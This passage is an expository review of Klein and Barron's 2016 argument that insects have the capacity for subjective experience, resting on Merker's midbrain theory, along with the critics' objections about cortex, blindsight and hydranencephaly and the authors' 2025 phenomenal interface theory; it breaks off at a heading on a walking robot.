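# Klein and Barron's 2016 argument for insect consciousness, its commentaries and the authors' response

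## From Merker's theory of the midbrain to the case for insects, 2005 to August 2016

In 2016 the philosopher Colin Klein and the neurobiologist Andrew Barron, both then at Macquarie University in Sydney, argued that insects have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be a honey bee or a fly, as there is for a dog but not for a rock. People usually judge animal minds by behaviour, which is hard with insects because they look and act so little like people. Barron and Klein (2018) remark in *What is it like to be a bee?* that an angry bee does not act much like an angry toddler. Klein and Barron instead started from a theory about which parts of the human brain make experience possible, asked what those parts do, and argued that the insect brain does the same thing with quite different anatomy.

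Barron and Klein (2016) first published the argument on 3 May 2016, in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Later that year Klein and Barron (2016) summarised and extended it in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, for the journal *Animal Sentience*. They added a reply to the objection that insects have too few neurons and an account of why jellyfish and nematode worms fall short. *Animal Sentience* practises open peer commentary, in which the journal publishes an article with short responses by other researchers and the original authors may then answer. The first round had nineteen commentaries, some of them by people who had already criticised the PNAS paper in letters to that journal, including the biologists Shelley Adamo and Brian Key.

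Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insect consciousness*, answered the commentaries under three headings. "Commitments" covers what they take subjective experience to be and how much they think the midbrain can do. "Conflicts" covers the role of the cortex (the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain) and whether any behaviour could show that an animal has experiences. "Consequences" covers pain, ethics and evolution.

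### What the authors mean by subjective experience

Klein and Barron use "subjective experience" to mean a basic awareness of the world, without further reflection on that awareness. On this definition, an animal can have subjective experience without thinking about its own thoughts, being aware of itself as a subject, or being able to report what it experiences. The phrase "something it is like" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who used it in 1974 to distinguish conscious creatures from everything else. Many philosophers call subjective experience "phenomenal consciousness". Most of the commentators call it "sentience", though some reserve that word for pleasant or unpleasant feelings.

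The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, whose theory Klein and Barron adopt, set the same threshold for consciousness. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), he cites a scale from Indian tradition that climbs from a bare "This" to "So this is I who am affected by this which is so". He counts every step as conscious, including the lowest.

Some philosophers hold that experience requires self-reflection, so they reject the case for insects from the start. Klein and Barron give three reasons for separating experience from self-reflection. First, they think most philosophers and scientists who study consciousness already do so. Second, the separation corrects for a human bias, since a definition based on self-reflection would favour the species best at it. Third, it leaves the question about insects open, since many people who accept it still doubt that insects experience anything. The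 third reason is more useful than the first, which will not persuade anyone who disagrees with the majority. In their response, Klein and Barron add the philosopher Michael Tye's example of human infants, who seem to have experiences well before they can reflect on them.

A further distinction, between the *capacity* for subjective experience and its *contents*, matters more to the argument. The capacity is the ability to have any experience at all, while the contents are whatever the animal experiences at a given moment. Someone with damage to the visual part of the cortex may lose much of their sight but still hear, feel and think. Klein and Barron accept that the cortex contributes a great deal to the contents of human experience, but they read the evidence from brain damage and anaesthesia as showing that the capacity depends on older structures underneath. Their claim about insects concerns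 only the capacity. A bee's experience may be far poorer than a person's, and the argument leaves open what it contains.

### Merker's theory of the midbrain

In *The liabilities of mobility*, Merker (2005) pointed out that people experience a stable world but are unaware of the corrections that keep it stable as their eyes and heads move, and of the thousands of muscle movements in an ordinary action. He inferred that consciousness arose as a solution to problems of decision-making in mobile animals with centralised brains.

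One of those problems has a name that goes back to the physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt in 1950. Whenever an animal moves, its senses register a change, even if nothing around it has changed. Reafference is this self-caused part of the sensory input, and the reafference problem is to separate it from movement in the world. Suppose an animal turns its head 30 degrees to the right. The image of a distant, stationary object should slide 30 degrees to the left. If the image slides 40 degrees to the left, the object itself has moved 10 degrees to the left:

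observed shift (40°) − shift caused by the animal's own turn (30°) = movement of the object (10°)

The subtraction is easy once the brain has an estimate of the animal's own turn, which can come from the balance organs, from sensors in muscles and joints, or from a copy of the motor command. American Scientist's *Expanding Consciousness* describes an experiment in which the correction went wrong. Researchers rotated a fly's head, glued it in place upside down and let the fly move. Each turn now produced visual signals opposite to those the fly's brain would normally receive, and the fly behaved erratically. For example, if a turn that should shift the image 30 degrees one way shifts it 30 degrees the other way, the usual subtraction gives 60 degrees of movement although the surroundings are still.

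Klein and Barron, following Merker, think it is more efficient for an animal to correct its spatial senses together, in a single model, than to correct each one separately. It should also be more accurate, since each sense carries different information about how the body is moving. Merker adds that image-forming eyes made the problem acute for early vertebrates. Once eyes can turn in their sockets, a spot on the retina no longer corresponds to a fixed direction from the body, and the brain cannot line up sight with hearing or touch unless it also tracks the eyes' position.

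Merker assigns much of this work to the superior colliculus, a layered structure in the roof of the midbrain that is usually called the tectum in vertebrates other than mammals. It contains stacked maps of space for vision, hearing and touch, and in some species also for infrared, electrical or echolocation signals. It uses information about balance and eye position to factor out the animal's own movement. The colliculus also seems to help choose targets. Macaques with damage to it can still move their eyes onto a target, but they make a smaller variety of eye movements and are hard to distract. This is roughly what we would expect if the damage impaired their ability to choose among targets but not their ability to reach them.

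The hypothalamus supplies this system with information about the body's needs. It monitors physiological state and helps to start feeding, defence, mating and other motivated behaviour. In the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, possible actions compete for control of movement. Pathways from the hypothalamus and basal ganglia reach the colliculus. Only some of these structures are anatomically part of the midbrain, but Klein and Barron use "midbrain" as shorthand for the whole set.

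Merker's own contribution is to explain why the three systems meet. Which need is most urgent, which target to approach and which action to take each depend on the other two. For example, a very hungry and slightly thirsty animal would go straight to food on the far side of a clearing if it considered only its hunger, but if the route passes a pool, stopping to drink takes almost no extra effort. Merker calls this three-way dependence the selection triangle. To exploit it, a brain has to represent needs, targets and actions in a common format. He proposes that the vertebrate brain does so by simulating a model body inside a model world. The simulation is corrected for movement and biased by current needs, and its output steers the real body. This is the behavioural core control system on which Klein and Barron build.

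The model's coordinate system has its origin in the head of the model body, and Merker suggests that people occupy this position when they are conscious. Objects appear to someone from that position, and Klein and Barron have this unified perspective in mind when they say that such a model makes subjective experience possible. The competition among actions already produces a decision, so no inner spectator has to watch the model and then decide. Klein and Barron also reject the suggestion, from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, that integrating information is enough by itself. In their view, the continuing connection between perception, the state of the body, memory and feedback from movement is what matters.

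The anatomy is much better supported than the conclusion about consciousness. Researchers have traced the pathways that join the colliculus to the hypothalamus and the basal ganglia. Merker hypothesized that these pathways implement a single three-way model, and further that an animal with such a model is conscious.

### From the midbrain to the insect brain

Nothing in an insect's head looks like a midbrain. Klein and Barron claim a functional analogy, a likeness in what two systems do, whatever their anatomy or ancestry. They draw it between the vertebrate midbrain and the insect brain as a whole, and match the parts by the work they do:

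| Function | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the moving animal in space | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
| Changing responses through experience | Several sites in the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Registering needs and bodily state | Hypothalamus and associated nuclei | Small clusters of modulatory neurons |
| Resolving competition between actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum |

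The central complex is a group of four areas spanning the midline of the brain. *The Insect Central Complex* (Heinze and Pfeiffer, 2018) describes it as conserved across insects. It receives information about moving objects, the insect's own body, and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, which many insects use as a compass. Klein and Barron cite the best single piece of evidence that it tracks the animal's heading, a 2015 experiment by Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman. A fruit fly, held in place, walked on a ball inside a virtual scene that turned as the fly turned. In a ring-shaped part of the central complex, a patch of neural activity moved around the ring as the fly changed heading. The patch kept tracking the fly's turns in darkness, when only the fly's own movement could guide it, though errors built up.

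Evidence from damage to the central complex supports the same conclusion. *Electrolytic lesions within central complex neuropils of the cockroach brain affect negotiation of barriers* describes cockroaches that turned abnormally and climbed badly over blocks after small lesions in or next to the complex. When the damage was to one side of one of the complex's areas, the cockroaches had trouble only with turns towards the opposite side.

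The mushroom bodies support learning and memory. In 2011, Martin Strube-Bloss, Martin Nawrot and Randolf Menzel trained honey bees to associate an odour with a reward and recorded from neurons that carry signals out of the mushroom bodies. About half the neurons gained or lost responses to particular odours, and the rewarded odour accounted for most of the change. The new pattern appeared three hours after training. Klein and Barron cite the result as evidence that the insect brain weights stimuli by their relevance to the insect.

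Insects regulate hunger, sleep and arousal with very few cells. A fruit fly that has learned to link a smell with sugar normally acts on the memory when hungry and ignores it when fed. In 2009 Michael Krashes and colleagues traced this switch to six dopamine neurons that connect to the mushroom bodies. Blocking those neurons made fed flies act on the memory, and stimulating them made hungry flies stop. In 2012 Qili Liu and colleagues found that two dopamine neurons connected to the central complex promote wakefulness. These results support the comparison with the hypothalamus quite well, since in both cases the state of the body changes what the animal does with the same information.

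The evidence for the last row of the table is weaker. The protocerebrum is a large region that connects the other parts and contributes to movement, and Klein and Barron hold that options compete there as they do in the basal ganglia. They cite a 2013 experiment in which Moshe Parnas and colleagues showed that inhibition in part of the fruit fly's protocerebrum helps the fly tell similar odours apart by increasing the contrast between them. That experiment shows competition between signals rather than between actions. For competition between actions, they rely on a paper by Barron and others that applies theories of vertebrate decision-making to insects. Later work has also made the division of roles between brain regions less clear. *Control of behavioural decisions is similar in insects and mammals* (Lammers, 2023) reports research which found that the mushroom bodies, long known for their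 role in memory, make a first behavioural decision themselves.

Other authors match the parts differently. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* pairs the central complex with the basal ganglia and the mushroom bodies with the hippocampus, a vertebrate memory structure. Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth, whom Klein and Barron cite, also link the central complex to the basal ganglia, on the grounds of common ancestry. These differences need not undermine an argument that compares whole systems, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on the individual rows of the table.

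The more serious gap is that an insect brain could contain a compass, a memory store and a hunger switch without joining them in the single model that Merker's theory requires. In *Insects join the consciousness fray*, Merker (2016) found the midline of the protocerebrum a plausible site for such a model, but said physiologists still had to show that the different kinds of information meet there in one coordinate system centred on the animal.

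### The objection that insects are decentralised

Merker welcomed the argument although he had excluded insects from his own account of consciousness in 2007. He had described the insect brain as in a sense only the foremost of a chain of ganglia, the clusters of neurons that run along the body, and doubted that it centrally controlled behaviour. An ant's body can survive without its brain and, with suitable stimulation, still perform many complex actions, whereas a vertebrate without its brain dies within seconds. Merker drew on work by Jennifer Altman and Jenny Kien. According to Klein and Barron, that work was inspired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose walking robot had layered controllers and no central planner.

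Klein and Barron call this picture outdated and cite as evidence the jewel wasp, which hunts cockroaches as live food for its larvae. Libersat and Gal (2014), in *Wasp Voodoo Rituals, Venom-Cocktails, and the Zombification of Cockroach Hosts*, describe how the wasp stings the cockroach in the head and injects venom in and around the central complex, among other places. The cockroach grooms itself for about half an hour and then largely stops walking of its own accord, although it can still walk when the wasp leads it by an antenna. Klein and Barron conclude that a small, chemically specific lesion near the central complex removes voluntary control of behaviour, so the brain must command the body.

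Follow-up experiments support part of this. Kaiser and Libersat, in *The role of the cerebral ganglia in the venom-induced behavioral manipulation*, found that cockroaches need the central complex to start walking spontaneously. Yet cockroaches that have lost the whole upper head ganglion, including the central complex, walk more than intact ones. The rest of the nervous system can evidently produce walking without that ganglion, which both starts and suppresses walking. Research on the fruit fly's connectome, the wiring diagram of its nervous system, has since revived the idea of local control. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* reports that the cognitive regions of the fly's brain make only weak, scattered connections to the parts that control movement, although nobody has yet tested experimentally what the newly mapped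 local loops do.

Local control of the legs does not refute the argument, however. Merker noted that the headless ant acts without relation to its distant surroundings, and Klein and Barron say the brain provides a model of the animal in its surroundings. Their argument requires the brain to decide where the insect goes and why, but the ganglia can control the stepping. Merker accepted in 2016 that their review helps correct the impression that insects lack central integration.

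### The Cambrian origin and the argument in premises

If the capacity for experience comes with this type of control system, it is as old as the system. Klein and Barron note that lampreys, jawless fish from an early branch of the vertebrate tree, have all the key structures. Similar structures may have existed in *Haikouichthys*, a large-eyed, fish-like animal from the Cambrian, more than 500 million years ago, when many of the major animal groups first appear as fossils. Crustaceans and arachnids have counterparts of the insect central complex, so it probably predates the split between the three groups, and some Cambrian arthropods had brains structurally similar to those of living insects and crustaceans. Klein and Barron therefore trace subjective experience to the Cambrian in both vertebrates and arthropods, but leave open whether it arose twice. If Strausfeld and Hirth are right about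 common ancestry, some form of the control system may be older than the split between the ancestors of insects and those of vertebrates. The dating depends on Klein and Barron's theory being correct, because a fossil can preserve the outline of a brain but not what the brain did.

*Insects could shed light on evolution of consciousness* quotes how Barron explained the core of the case to a reporter: "It's doing the same job." The full argument has four premises.

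1. **Vertebrates:** the midbrain system supports the capacity for subjective experience.
2. **Vertebrates:** it does so because it joins information about the surroundings, the moving body, current needs and past experience in a single model from the animal's point of view, and uses that model to select actions.
3. **Insects:** the insect brain carries out the same kind of processing, unified to a similar degree.
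4. **Vertebrates and insects together:** if two animals do not differ fundamentally in this kind of processing, they cannot differ in whether they have the capacity. Klein and Barron state this premise most plainly in their response to the commentaries.
5. **Conclusion:** insects have the capacity for subjective experience. The authors assert this flatly in the title of the target article and more cautiously in its abstract, where they write that insects "may also have" it.

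## The dispute over whether the midbrain is enough, 2016 to 2025

Klein and Barron's first premise is that the midbrain is enough for experience in vertebrates. If experience requires a cortex, which insects lack, the argument fails however closely the insect brain matches the vertebrate midbrain. Klein and Barron gave the premise only a few paragraphs in the target article and otherwise referred readers to Merker. Several commentators thought it was the weakest part of the argument.

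The evidence comes from people, who can report what they experience. Klein and Barron note that many general anaesthetics act mainly on structures beneath the cortex. Renewed activity in those structures predicts when patients will wake from anaesthesia or recover from a coma or a vegetative state (being awake at times but showing no sign of awareness). Damage to the midbrain can impair or abolish consciousness. People can lose whole categories of experience when the cortex is damaged, but no single part of it seems necessary for having any experience at all. Klein and Barron also rely on Merker's account of children with hydranencephaly, who are born with little or no cortex and still respond to the people around them.

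Most of these findings show that people need a working midbrain to be conscious, which few neuroscientists dispute. The philosopher Christopher Hill (2016), in *Insects*, objects that they do not show that a midbrain is enough. Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* similarly describes the wider dispute as whether the structures beneath the cortex merely power the cortex or can sustain a basic consciousness by themselves. The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson (2016), in *Is cortex unnecessary?*, also separates supporting experience from being sufficient for it. He went through Klein and Barron's sources one at a time and concluded that they had overestimated their evidence.

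### Anaesthesia and the anterior cingulate cortex

In 2012 Långsjö and colleagues imaged people's brains as they regained consciousness after anaesthesia. Klein and Barron cite the study for its findings about structures beneath the cortex, but Allen-Hermanson points out that Långsjö and colleagues also call "minimal cortical activity" necessary. The smallest set of active regions included parts of the frontal and parietal lobes and the anterior cingulate, a strip of cortex on the inner surface of each hemisphere. The anterior cingulate is also essential in Nicholas Schiff's 2010 theory of recovery from brain injury, which Klein and Barron cite too.

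Klein and Barron reply that the quotation leaves out an important word. The full sentence reads "only minimal cortical activity is necessary at this point", and according to the next sentence, a conscious state emerges before the cortex recovers the processing that rich experience requires. They also say the study's images show very little cortical activity outside the anterior cingulate.

The fuller passage supports Klein and Barron on the order of events, since a basic conscious state returns before most of the cortex recovers. But on its account some cortical activity is necessary, so it cannot show that the midbrain is enough. Klein and Barron therefore have to argue that the anterior cingulate is dispensable. They say that Schiff includes it only because of its connections with deeper structures, and that damage to one side of it usually disturbs emotion rather than consciousness. Damage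 to both sides can cause akinetic mutism, in which patients are awake but hardly move or speak. Klein and Barron say there is substantial evidence that these patients are still conscious, citing a paper by Klein.

Their argument also draws support from a patient whom Carissa Philippi and colleagues described in 2012. He had extensive damage to the anterior cingulate on both sides and to two other cortical areas, but was still self-aware. So the anterior cingulate is probably not essential, although other parts of his cortex survived.

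### What patients with cortical damage can show

The main difficulty with all the evidence from brain damage is that some cortex survives. Experience might survive the loss of any particular cortical region and still require some cortex, just as an aircraft with four engines may be able to fly after losing any one of them but not all four. Philippi and colleagues wrote that their findings fit both the hypothesis that cortical activity is unnecessary and the possibility that the patient's remaining cortex was critical. Allen-Hermanson adds that the patient had recovered through changes in how his cortex worked.

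He makes a similar point about a man known as Patient B, who still had feelings after losing the insula on both sides of his brain. The insula is a region of cortex associated with pain and emotion. Key had objected that other cortical areas involved in pain were intact. Merker found it implausible that they could stand in for such a major one. Allen-Hermanson called the case intriguing but inconclusive, partly because the observations included no quantitative testing or imaging.

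One of his examples is weaker than he suggests. In 2014 Guillaume Herbet and colleagues reported that interfering with the posterior cingulate, a neighbouring area of cortex, made a patient unresponsive and unaware of his surroundings. But the patient reportedly entered a dream-like state, and a dream is still an experience. The case therefore fits Klein and Barron's view that the cortex shapes the contents of experience at least as well as it fits the view that experience requires the cortex.

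Klein and Barron allow that cortical damage could abolish experience, but only through its effects on the structures underneath. This makes the premise hard to test, because a counterexample would have to be a patient who had lost all experience while the midbrain system still worked normally, and such a patient could not report the loss.

### Blindsight

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can turn towards objects there or follow them as they move. In a variant called type 2 blindsight, patients report a bare awareness that something is there. Merker had used such reports as evidence for his theory. Allen-Hermanson answers that researchers have traced this awareness to surviving islands of the primary visual cortex or to other visual areas of the cortex, so it is not evidence of what the midbrain can do alone.

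Patients who report no awareness at all present a harder problem. Their superior colliculus is intact and still receives signals from the eyes. In Merker's theory, this structure places visible targets in the brain's model of the world. If the patients can track an object without seeing it, the object seems to be in the model but not in their experience.

Klein and Barron reply that they expect damage to the visual cortex to remove visual contents, and that they take no position on whether the structures beneath it are sufficient for any particular visual experience in people. This is consistent, but it weakens their second premise, that the model explains why there is experience at all. If an object can be in the model without being experienced, something else must determine whether it is experienced. One possible reply draws on the target article, where they warn that the cortex and deeper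 structures inhibit each other in complicated ways, so damage to the visual cortex might also disturb the colliculus. They would need to show that this happens in these patients.

Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, note that removing the superior colliculus in rodents and primates has only modest effects on vision, while damage to the primary visual cortex makes people blind. This counts against the colliculus as the place where visual experience arises. It does not test the claim about capacity, because the animals keep the rest of the midbrain system and their other senses.

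### Children born with little or no cortex

Hill says that Merker needs examples of people who are conscious with almost no cortex to show that the midbrain is enough for consciousness. Children with hydranencephaly are the obvious candidates. In 2004 Merker spent a week at Disney World with five families whose children had the condition. Scientific American recounts that the children giggled, played with toys and reacted to events around them, and that Merker could not believe they felt nothing.

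Hill does not think their behaviour is sophisticated enough to show consciousness. People with blindsight can orient to objects and track them without awareness. Hill thinks that smiles and cries, like those of infants, might express unconscious needs and prompt parents to provide care. He also suspects that observers attribute feelings too readily. Viewers of a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel can hardly help seeing emotions in two triangles and a circle that move around the screen.

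The comparison with infants is a problem for Hill, because most people are confident that infants have experiences. If infants' behaviour does not justify that confidence, the most likely justification is that they have a cortex, but the dispute is about whether a cortex matters. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms, who has also spent time with children with hydranencephaly, told Scientific American that the evidence that these children have feelings is the same as the evidence that dogs and cats do.

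A more damaging objection is that nobody knows how much working cortex these children had. Key suggested that the more responsive children might have more of it. Merker answered that the remaining tissue need not function, and that poor care may explain why so many of the children do badly. But Key and colleagues point out that he did not analyse images of the five children's brains or test their senses and behaviour quantitatively. Merker had described his own account as preliminary. Allen-Hermanson accepts that some of these children may be conscious, but he doubts that informal observation can establish that a particular child has no working cortex. He calls the studies "hugely oversold" as support for the first premise. Brain scans and systematic tests of the same children would answer his objection, though not Hill's.

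### The reply that the claim concerns only the capacity

Several commentators took Klein and Barron to mean that the midbrain is sufficient for experience. Klein and Barron answer that, strictly speaking, their claim is only about the capacity for experience. Whether an animal exercises that capacity at a given time, and what it then experiences, may depend on many other structures. They had encouraged the stronger reading in their PNAS abstract, where they call the midbrain's model "sufficient for subjective experience". In the *Animal Sentience* article, they say that midbrain structures are "sufficient to support the capacity".

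The reply deals well with objections about the loss of sight or other kinds of content, but it gives less support to the claim about insects, because "capacity" is ambiguous. If it means that a brain with only the midbrain's functions can have experiences, the argument covers insects, but Klein and Barron need the evidence of sufficiency that Hill and Allen-Hermanson say is missing. If it means only that these functions make experience possible when other structures are also working, human patients provide good evidence for it. But insects might lack those other structures, so they could have the "capacity" and never experience anything.

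Klein and Barron add that humans and insects cannot differ in capacity because their types of processing do not differ fundamentally. But humans also have a cortex, so this is true only if nothing the cortex does matters to the capacity, which the critics deny.

### Losing a cortex and never having had one

Klein and Barron also answer the evidence from brain damage by distinguishing an animal with a damaged cortex from one that never had a cortex. They draw on Mallatt and Feinberg, a biologist and a psychiatrist who mostly support the case for insects but find parts of Merker's theory controversial. Mallatt and Feinberg suggest that once the cortex evolved, it took over functions that older structures had performed. If so, damage to a person's cortex could abolish experiences that a fish has without a cortex.

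This is a reasonable defence of the case for fish and insects, but it weakens the human evidence for the first premise. If other parts of the human brain have taken over some of the midbrain functions that produce experience, studies of people cannot show that the midbrain is sufficient for it. Klein and Barron cautiously accept Merker's claim that people can be conscious without a cortex, and say that they do not strictly need it. Yet they describe the effects of interventions in humans as an important part of their evidence. Without a case of a conscious person who lacks a cortex, they would have to establish sufficiency in animals that cannot report experiences.

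Children with hydranencephaly fall between the two cases, since their brains develop largely without a working cortex. If these children are conscious, a cortex is not necessary for all human experience, and the main objection to insect consciousness is much weaker. It would still be unclear whether the midbrain plays the same role in an ordinary human brain, because these children's midbrains may keep or acquire functions that the cortex performs in other people.

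### Tests in people and in insects

Whether the midbrain is enough for consciousness in humans remains an open question. In *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, the introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) hope that future scientists will be able to separate the contributions of the brainstem, the thalamus and the cortex, but say that the field is "not there yet". Focused ultrasound, a new method, may let researchers stimulate deep structures directly through the skull. The philosopher Matthias Michel, who thinks that even seeing a dim light requires something like a cortex, told Scientific American that he would be impressed, and might change his mind, if someone who had lost the sensation of pain through cortical damage regained it during stimulation of a deeper structure.

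Merker proposed two tests for insects in his commentary. The first is a physiological search for a single coordinate system centred on the animal. Finding one would fill the largest gap in the third premise, but only someone who already accepted Merker's theory would take it as evidence of experience.

His second test looks for an insect counterpart of absence epilepsy, in which people briefly lose awareness while still awake and may continue with automatic movements. If insects had similar episodes, Merker would expect the flexible, spontaneous actions that the neurobiologist Björn Brembs has described in insects to disappear during them, leaving only automatic behaviour. He thinks observing this would come about as close to demonstrating insect experience as outside observation is likely to. The result would show that insects have two waking states, one with more flexible behaviour than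 the other. Concluding that the more flexible state is the conscious one would still depend on the comparison with humans.

### Key's demand for a brain that monitors itself

Key (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?*, says that no scientifically plausible theory places experience in the midbrain. He proposes instead that, to have experience, an animal needs "observer" networks, which monitor the networks that process its senses. This is metarepresentation, in which a nervous system represents its own processing. He cites computer simulations in which one network learned to predict the outcome of another's activity from its internal states. He also proposes that the brain must condense detailed sensory information into statistical summaries, because working memory is too limited to hold the detail.

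Klein and Barron object that an observer network sounds like a brain within the brain. They add that if metarepresentations are just statistical summaries or recurrent networks (networks with feedback loops), insects have them. Neurons in the parts of the insect brain that process smell and vision summarise sensory information, and central regions send signals back to them. These circuits meet Key's second requirement fairly well, at least for making the summaries. They do not meet the first, because a feedback loop can adjust a signal without representing how the brain processes it. Klein and Barron doubt that Key would accept these circuits.

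Key and colleagues had also written to PNAS to object to the original paper. In their published reply, Klein and Barron said the "hard problem" of why brain processes come with experience is hard because nobody yet knows what a satisfying answer would look like. They expect studies of how different animal brains work to help.

By 2021 Key's requirement was much more specific. Key and colleagues argue that experience depends on two layers of forward models, which are circuits that predict what another circuit will do. Suppose that a signal *S* from burnt skin enters a sensory pathway, which produces a response *R*. The first model receives a copy of *S* and predicts *R*. A separate comparator subtracts the prediction from the actual response, and the model uses the error to improve. The second model predicts the output of the first, and also receives information *G* from the rest of the brain:

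first prediction: P₁ = f₁(S), with error R − P₁

second prediction: P₂ = f₂(S, G), with error P₁ − P₂

The brain then broadcasts the second prediction widely. Key and colleagues regard this arrangement as necessary for experience but not sufficient. They say one model would not be enough, because the cerebellum uses forward models to control movement and people can be aware without a cerebellum.

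Key and colleagues then looked for the arrangement in the fruit fly, using its responses to harmful stimuli. In larvae, the nerve cord can produce the rolling escape movement through a pathway with no external monitor. Dopamine neurons that connect to the mushroom bodies compare harmful input with an expected signal, but Key and colleagues placed these neurons inside the learning circuit, where they mix information about smell and harm. In the adult fly, they found that part of the central complex helps with avoidance but lacks the connections their model requires. They concluded that fruit flies cannot feel pain, although they said they had not proved insects incapable of experience and that their knowledge of the wiring might be incomplete.

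Key's position had become more favourable to comparison across species, since the paper requires only certain computations, not a cortex. But its argument that these computations are necessary relies on human cases in which damage to the relevant circuits disturbs experience. Adam Shriver, a philosopher of cognitive science, had questioned this kind of inference in his commentary on Key's earlier article about fish. The brain can reorganise after damage, so a cortical region can play a direct role in someone's pain at a particular time without being necessary for pain. The inference from what human pain requires to what any animal's experience requires is weaker still. Circuits for harmful stimuli also do not settle whether a fly has visual experience. In 2015 Anmo Kim and colleagues found that flies use a copy of their own motor commands to cancel the visual effects of a turn, which involves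 at least one layer of prediction.

### Phenomenal interface theory

Klein and Barron returned to the subject in November 2025 with *Phenomenal interface theory*, which describes their earlier work as a loose generalisation of Merker's claims and offers a more abstract replacement. They keep the central idea that experience arises from the way mobile animals combine information about the world, their own movement and their needs in order to act. They still think that structures beneath the cortex do this in vertebrates, and that insects have a counterpart.

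The new theory no longer requires Merker's simple map of a body in a world. A "phenomenal interface" is any process that converts different kinds of information into a common form and uses it to estimate the value of possible actions. Each estimate is a list of values, one for each of the animal's goals. For example, a nearby flower might score 5 for nectar and 1 for safety, and a distant flower 3 and 4. The interface keeps these scores separate, and a later process chooses between the flowers, sometimes depending on the circumstances. In 2016 Klein and Barron included the competition between actions in the system they thought made experience possible, but they now place the final choice after the interface.

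They assign the interface in insects to the central complex and the mushroom bodies together. The central complex corrects for the insect's movement and so provides a point of view, while the mushroom bodies attach learned values to what the insect encounters. This minimal point of view represents the world "from here" and need not include a representation of a self.

The cortex also has a clearer role. It feeds the results of elaborate processing into the interface, and they become conscious only when they arrive there. Klein and Barron can therefore answer another of Hill's objections, that the cortex also integrates the senses. Hill had cited an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the parietal cortex interfered with the combination of sight and touch. On the new theory, the cortex can integrate the senses, but the result remains unconscious until it reaches the interface.

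The paper offers no new human evidence for that restriction. Klein and Barron openly begin by assuming that activity in certain kinds of structure is sufficient for consciousness. They compare themselves to the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who used the positions of genes on chromosomes to explain why some are inherited together, without knowing how chromosomes carried heredity. They again cite Merker on the role of structures beneath the cortex, along with the studies of Patient B and of Philippi's patient that Allen-Hermanson had found inconclusive. Someone who rejected the first premise in 2016 therefore has little reason to accept it now.

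Klein and Barron also want to exclude systems that do something similar in a different way. They call their position realizer functionalism, meaning that the theory applies only to the particular kind of process that performs the function in animals, not to everything that fits a description of that function. They call this process π and say its details are unknown. On their account, a room-cleaning robot probably lacks π, although it moves about and maps its surroundings. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose drives mostly run in parallel and inhibit one another instead of being converted into a common form, probably lacks it too. They claim that insects have π despite their very different circuitry, but they leave open how abstractly to describe it. The theory would include the nematode if the description were loose enough, and could exclude even the bee if it were too strict.

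## The dispute over which functions and behaviours show experience, 2016 to 2025

Even if the midbrain is enough for experience in people, Klein and Barron still have to say which of its functions matter and show that insects share them. Some critics objected that existing robots have the same functions, while others doubted that insects have them.

### A jellyfish, a nematode and a bee

Klein and Barron reject theories that extend experience to plants, to every complex system or to matter in general, and they use three animals to show where they set the limit.

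Box jellyfish swim actively and hunt with eyes that have lenses, but they have no central control. Each sense organ separately adjusts the nerves and muscles near it, and these local changes steer the animal. Nothing in the jellyfish brings together the information from its sense organs, so Klein and Barron think it has no experience.

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, has a centralised nervous system. It combines signals about temperature, touch, chemicals and the state of its own body, and it can learn and remember. According to Klein and Barron, however, it has no spatial senses, so it cannot tell where it is or where nearby objects lie. A hungry nematode moves only in response to its immediate surroundings, becoming more active and dispersing at random. A hungry bee flies to a place where it has found food before, even if there is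 no food there now, which requires it to relate a present need to a remembered place and to its own position.

Klein and Barron also exclude all plants and, as far as they knew in 2016, all existing artefacts, because these lack the right kind of central modelling.

The comparison makes Klein and Barron's theory more precise but cannot test it, because nobody has independent evidence that the worm experiences nothing. Edelman, Moyal and Fekete (2016), in *To bee or not to bee?*, support the case for insects but question the exclusion of the worm. They accept that an animal without spatial senses lacks experience of the vertebrate kind, but ask why it should have none at all. They think a self at the centre of experience is only one of the things that experience can contain. Klein and Barron, by contrast, cautiously accept the claim, which the philosopher Mark Rowlands attributed to them in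 his commentary, that subjective experience is closely tied to having a first-person perspective.

By 2025 Klein and Barron still excluded the worm, but their main reason had changed from its lack of spatial senses to how it handles competing drives. This suggests that the exclusion is partly a starting point of the theory rather than a result of it.

Two other commentaries related the case for insect consciousness to different theories of which function matters for consciousness. Murray Shanahan, a cognitive scientist, discussed global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once. Klein and Barron had assumed that such broadcasting required more sophistication than insects have, but they found some points of agreement with him. The psychologists Ezequiel Morsella and Erica Walker drew on passive frame theory, which links consciousness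 to selecting actions for the skeletal muscles. Klein and Barron thought an adapted version of this theory might be an interesting parallel to their own.

### Neuron numbers

A honey bee has fewer than one million neurons in its brain. A mouse has 68 million, a rhesus monkey 6.4 billion and a human 86 billion. Mallatt and Feinberg were undecided about insect consciousness largely because of these numbers.

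Klein and Barron reply that the number of neurons matters only if it changes how the brain is organised. Insects do a lot with few neurons. The nucleus accumbens, part of the human reward system, is larger than a whole bee brain, yet a bee performs similar reward functions with clusters of just a few neurons. Klein and Barron accept that large brains are probably more precise and more robust, and can store more.

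Adamo (2016), in *Subjective experience in insects*, raises an evolutionary objection. Any extra neurons needed for experience would take up a larger share of a small brain, so natural selection might favour experience less strongly in insects than in mammals. This argument assumes that experience needs extra neurons. If Klein and Barron are right that experience comes with the system that controls behaviour, insects already have the neurons it requires, and the objection does not apply.

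### The walking robot

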